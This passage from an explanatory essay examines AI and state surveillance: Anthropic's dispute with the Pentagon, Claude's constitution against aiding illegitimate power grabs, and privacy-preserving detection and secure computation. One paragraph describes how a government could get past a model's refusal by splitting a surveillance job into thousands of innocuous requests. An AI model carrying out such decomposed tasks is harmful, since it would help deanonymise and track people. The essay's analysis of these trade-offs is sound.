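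On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and defence contracts, and Lin's ruling against the broader ban stands.

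Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. One supplier's refusal therefore delays a government only until it finds another. If every capable supplier refused, the government would have to build its own model or compel one of them. The blacklisting makes a united refusal less likely, since Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

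### Training a model to refuse

A company can also try to build the refusal into the model. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to describe how the model should behave. It tells Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such seizures have traditionally needed many people to cooperate, and the constitution tells Claude to act as one of these "many hands" and refuse. Helping with the most extreme seizures is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

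Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. This directly addresses the worry that AI could replace the people who might disobey a dictator. If this safeguard worked, it could block both interpreting and responding.

But surveillance consists mostly of small tasks that don't look like a coup. A model that would refuse to list a president's enemies might still match a name to an anonymous comment. Newer Claude models hardly ever refused that request in tests by Desai and colleagues. A government could split a large job into thousands of such requests, none of which would reveal the job's purpose.

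The constitution also covers Anthropic's general-access models, but not necessarily the versions it makes for special customers. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution, and a government can choose a model from a company that has no such rule. Under the appeals court's decision, a model that refuses more reliably gives the Pentagon a stronger case for excluding it.

### What the restraints cost

Each of these restraints can also protect a criminal. A town without plate readers may take longer to find a kidnapper's car, and an AI that refuses to analyse purchased records might miss a terrorist who appears in them.

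Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports Flock's claim that its cameras helped with about a million police investigations and found about 10,000 missing people in a year. Spread over 6,000 cities, that is about 170 investigations and fewer than two missing people per city. Police would have solved many of these cases anyway. But if Flock's figures are right and even one in a hundred of the missing people would otherwise have died, the cameras saved 100 lives. A council deciding whether to cancel its contract should take its share of those lives into account.

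Limits on surveillance would do far more harm if someone discovered what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. A rule that keeps the police from reading everybody's messages would also keep them from reading those of the few people planning an attack. That possibility counts against any restraint that nobody could lift in an emergency.

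Narrower restraints can keep more of the benefits. Flock has cut its default data storage period from 30 days to seven. A week of data should still help police find a car stolen yesterday, but it would help less with a crime that nobody reports for a month. Flagstaff, Arizona, shortened its storage period to 14 days and limited sharing to two local agencies. The city still dropped the cameras, so these limits may have come too late to restore trust.

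### Asking only one question

Some researchers think better technology could reduce this trade-off. Suppose 100,000 people with bags pass through a railway station every day. If guards opened every bag, they would see everyone's medicines, letters and underwear. A detector could instead test each bag for explosives and alert the guards only if it detected some. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, guards would open about 100 bags a day. They would learn only that the detector found no explosives in the other 99,900.

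In a 2018 talk on the future of surveillance, Garfinkel explored how to apply this approach to data. In a later paper, Garfinkel, Andrew Trask and others called it "structured transparency". People decide in advance who may learn what, from which information and for what purpose. The system then has to let each recipient learn that and nothing else.

Cryptography can do this even when the information belongs to several organisations. Suppose a gang robs banks in three towns, and about 50,000 phones were near each bank at the time. Normally, the police would collect all three lists and look for numbers that appear on each. Secure computation lets the phone companies scramble their lists so that software can compare them without revealing them. The police might receive two phone numbers and learn nothing about the owners of the others. One could still belong to a lorry driver who happened to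 be in all three towns, so the police would need other evidence before arresting anyone.

Barez and colleagues also propose tamper-proof logs that record every use of a surveillance system, so that journalists and campaigners can check whether officials followed the rules. This would partly implement Brin's idea of watching the watchers. But they find that public bodies almost never switch on such safeguards by default.

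A very selective detector can also make enforcement easier. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug dog's sniff of a car during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, because it reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. The less a machine reveals about innocent people, the weaker their constitutional objection to it, and the easier it becomes for a government to use it on everybody. Fallon's detector for the bedroom drawer raises this problem. Structured transparency protects privacy, but it doesn't prevent zero tolerance of whatever the detector is built to find.

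Officials could also change what a detector looks for. A station detector might start with explosives, add cannabis the next year and then look for banned leaflets, much as the Watcher in Re's story spread from terrorism to petty crime. Something similar has happened with number plate data. Officials in Dayton, Ohio, found that their data had reached federal immigration authorities, and a local newspaper found searches that listed reasons such as "immigration" and "abortion".

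How easily the operators of a surveillance system can switch it to a new target depends on the equipment. They would have to replace a chemical sensor for explosives to read leaflets, but a camera connected to a general-purpose AI needs only a new instruction. For example, an officer who can search footage for a hat by typing a description can search for a protest badge just as easily.

One safeguard would be to divide control of the question. A court, the legislature and an independent inspector could each hold a digital key, and the system would accept a new question only if all three agreed. The police could not then add leaflets to the question on their own. But if one political party appointed the judges, the legislators and the inspector, that party could change the question whenever it liked.
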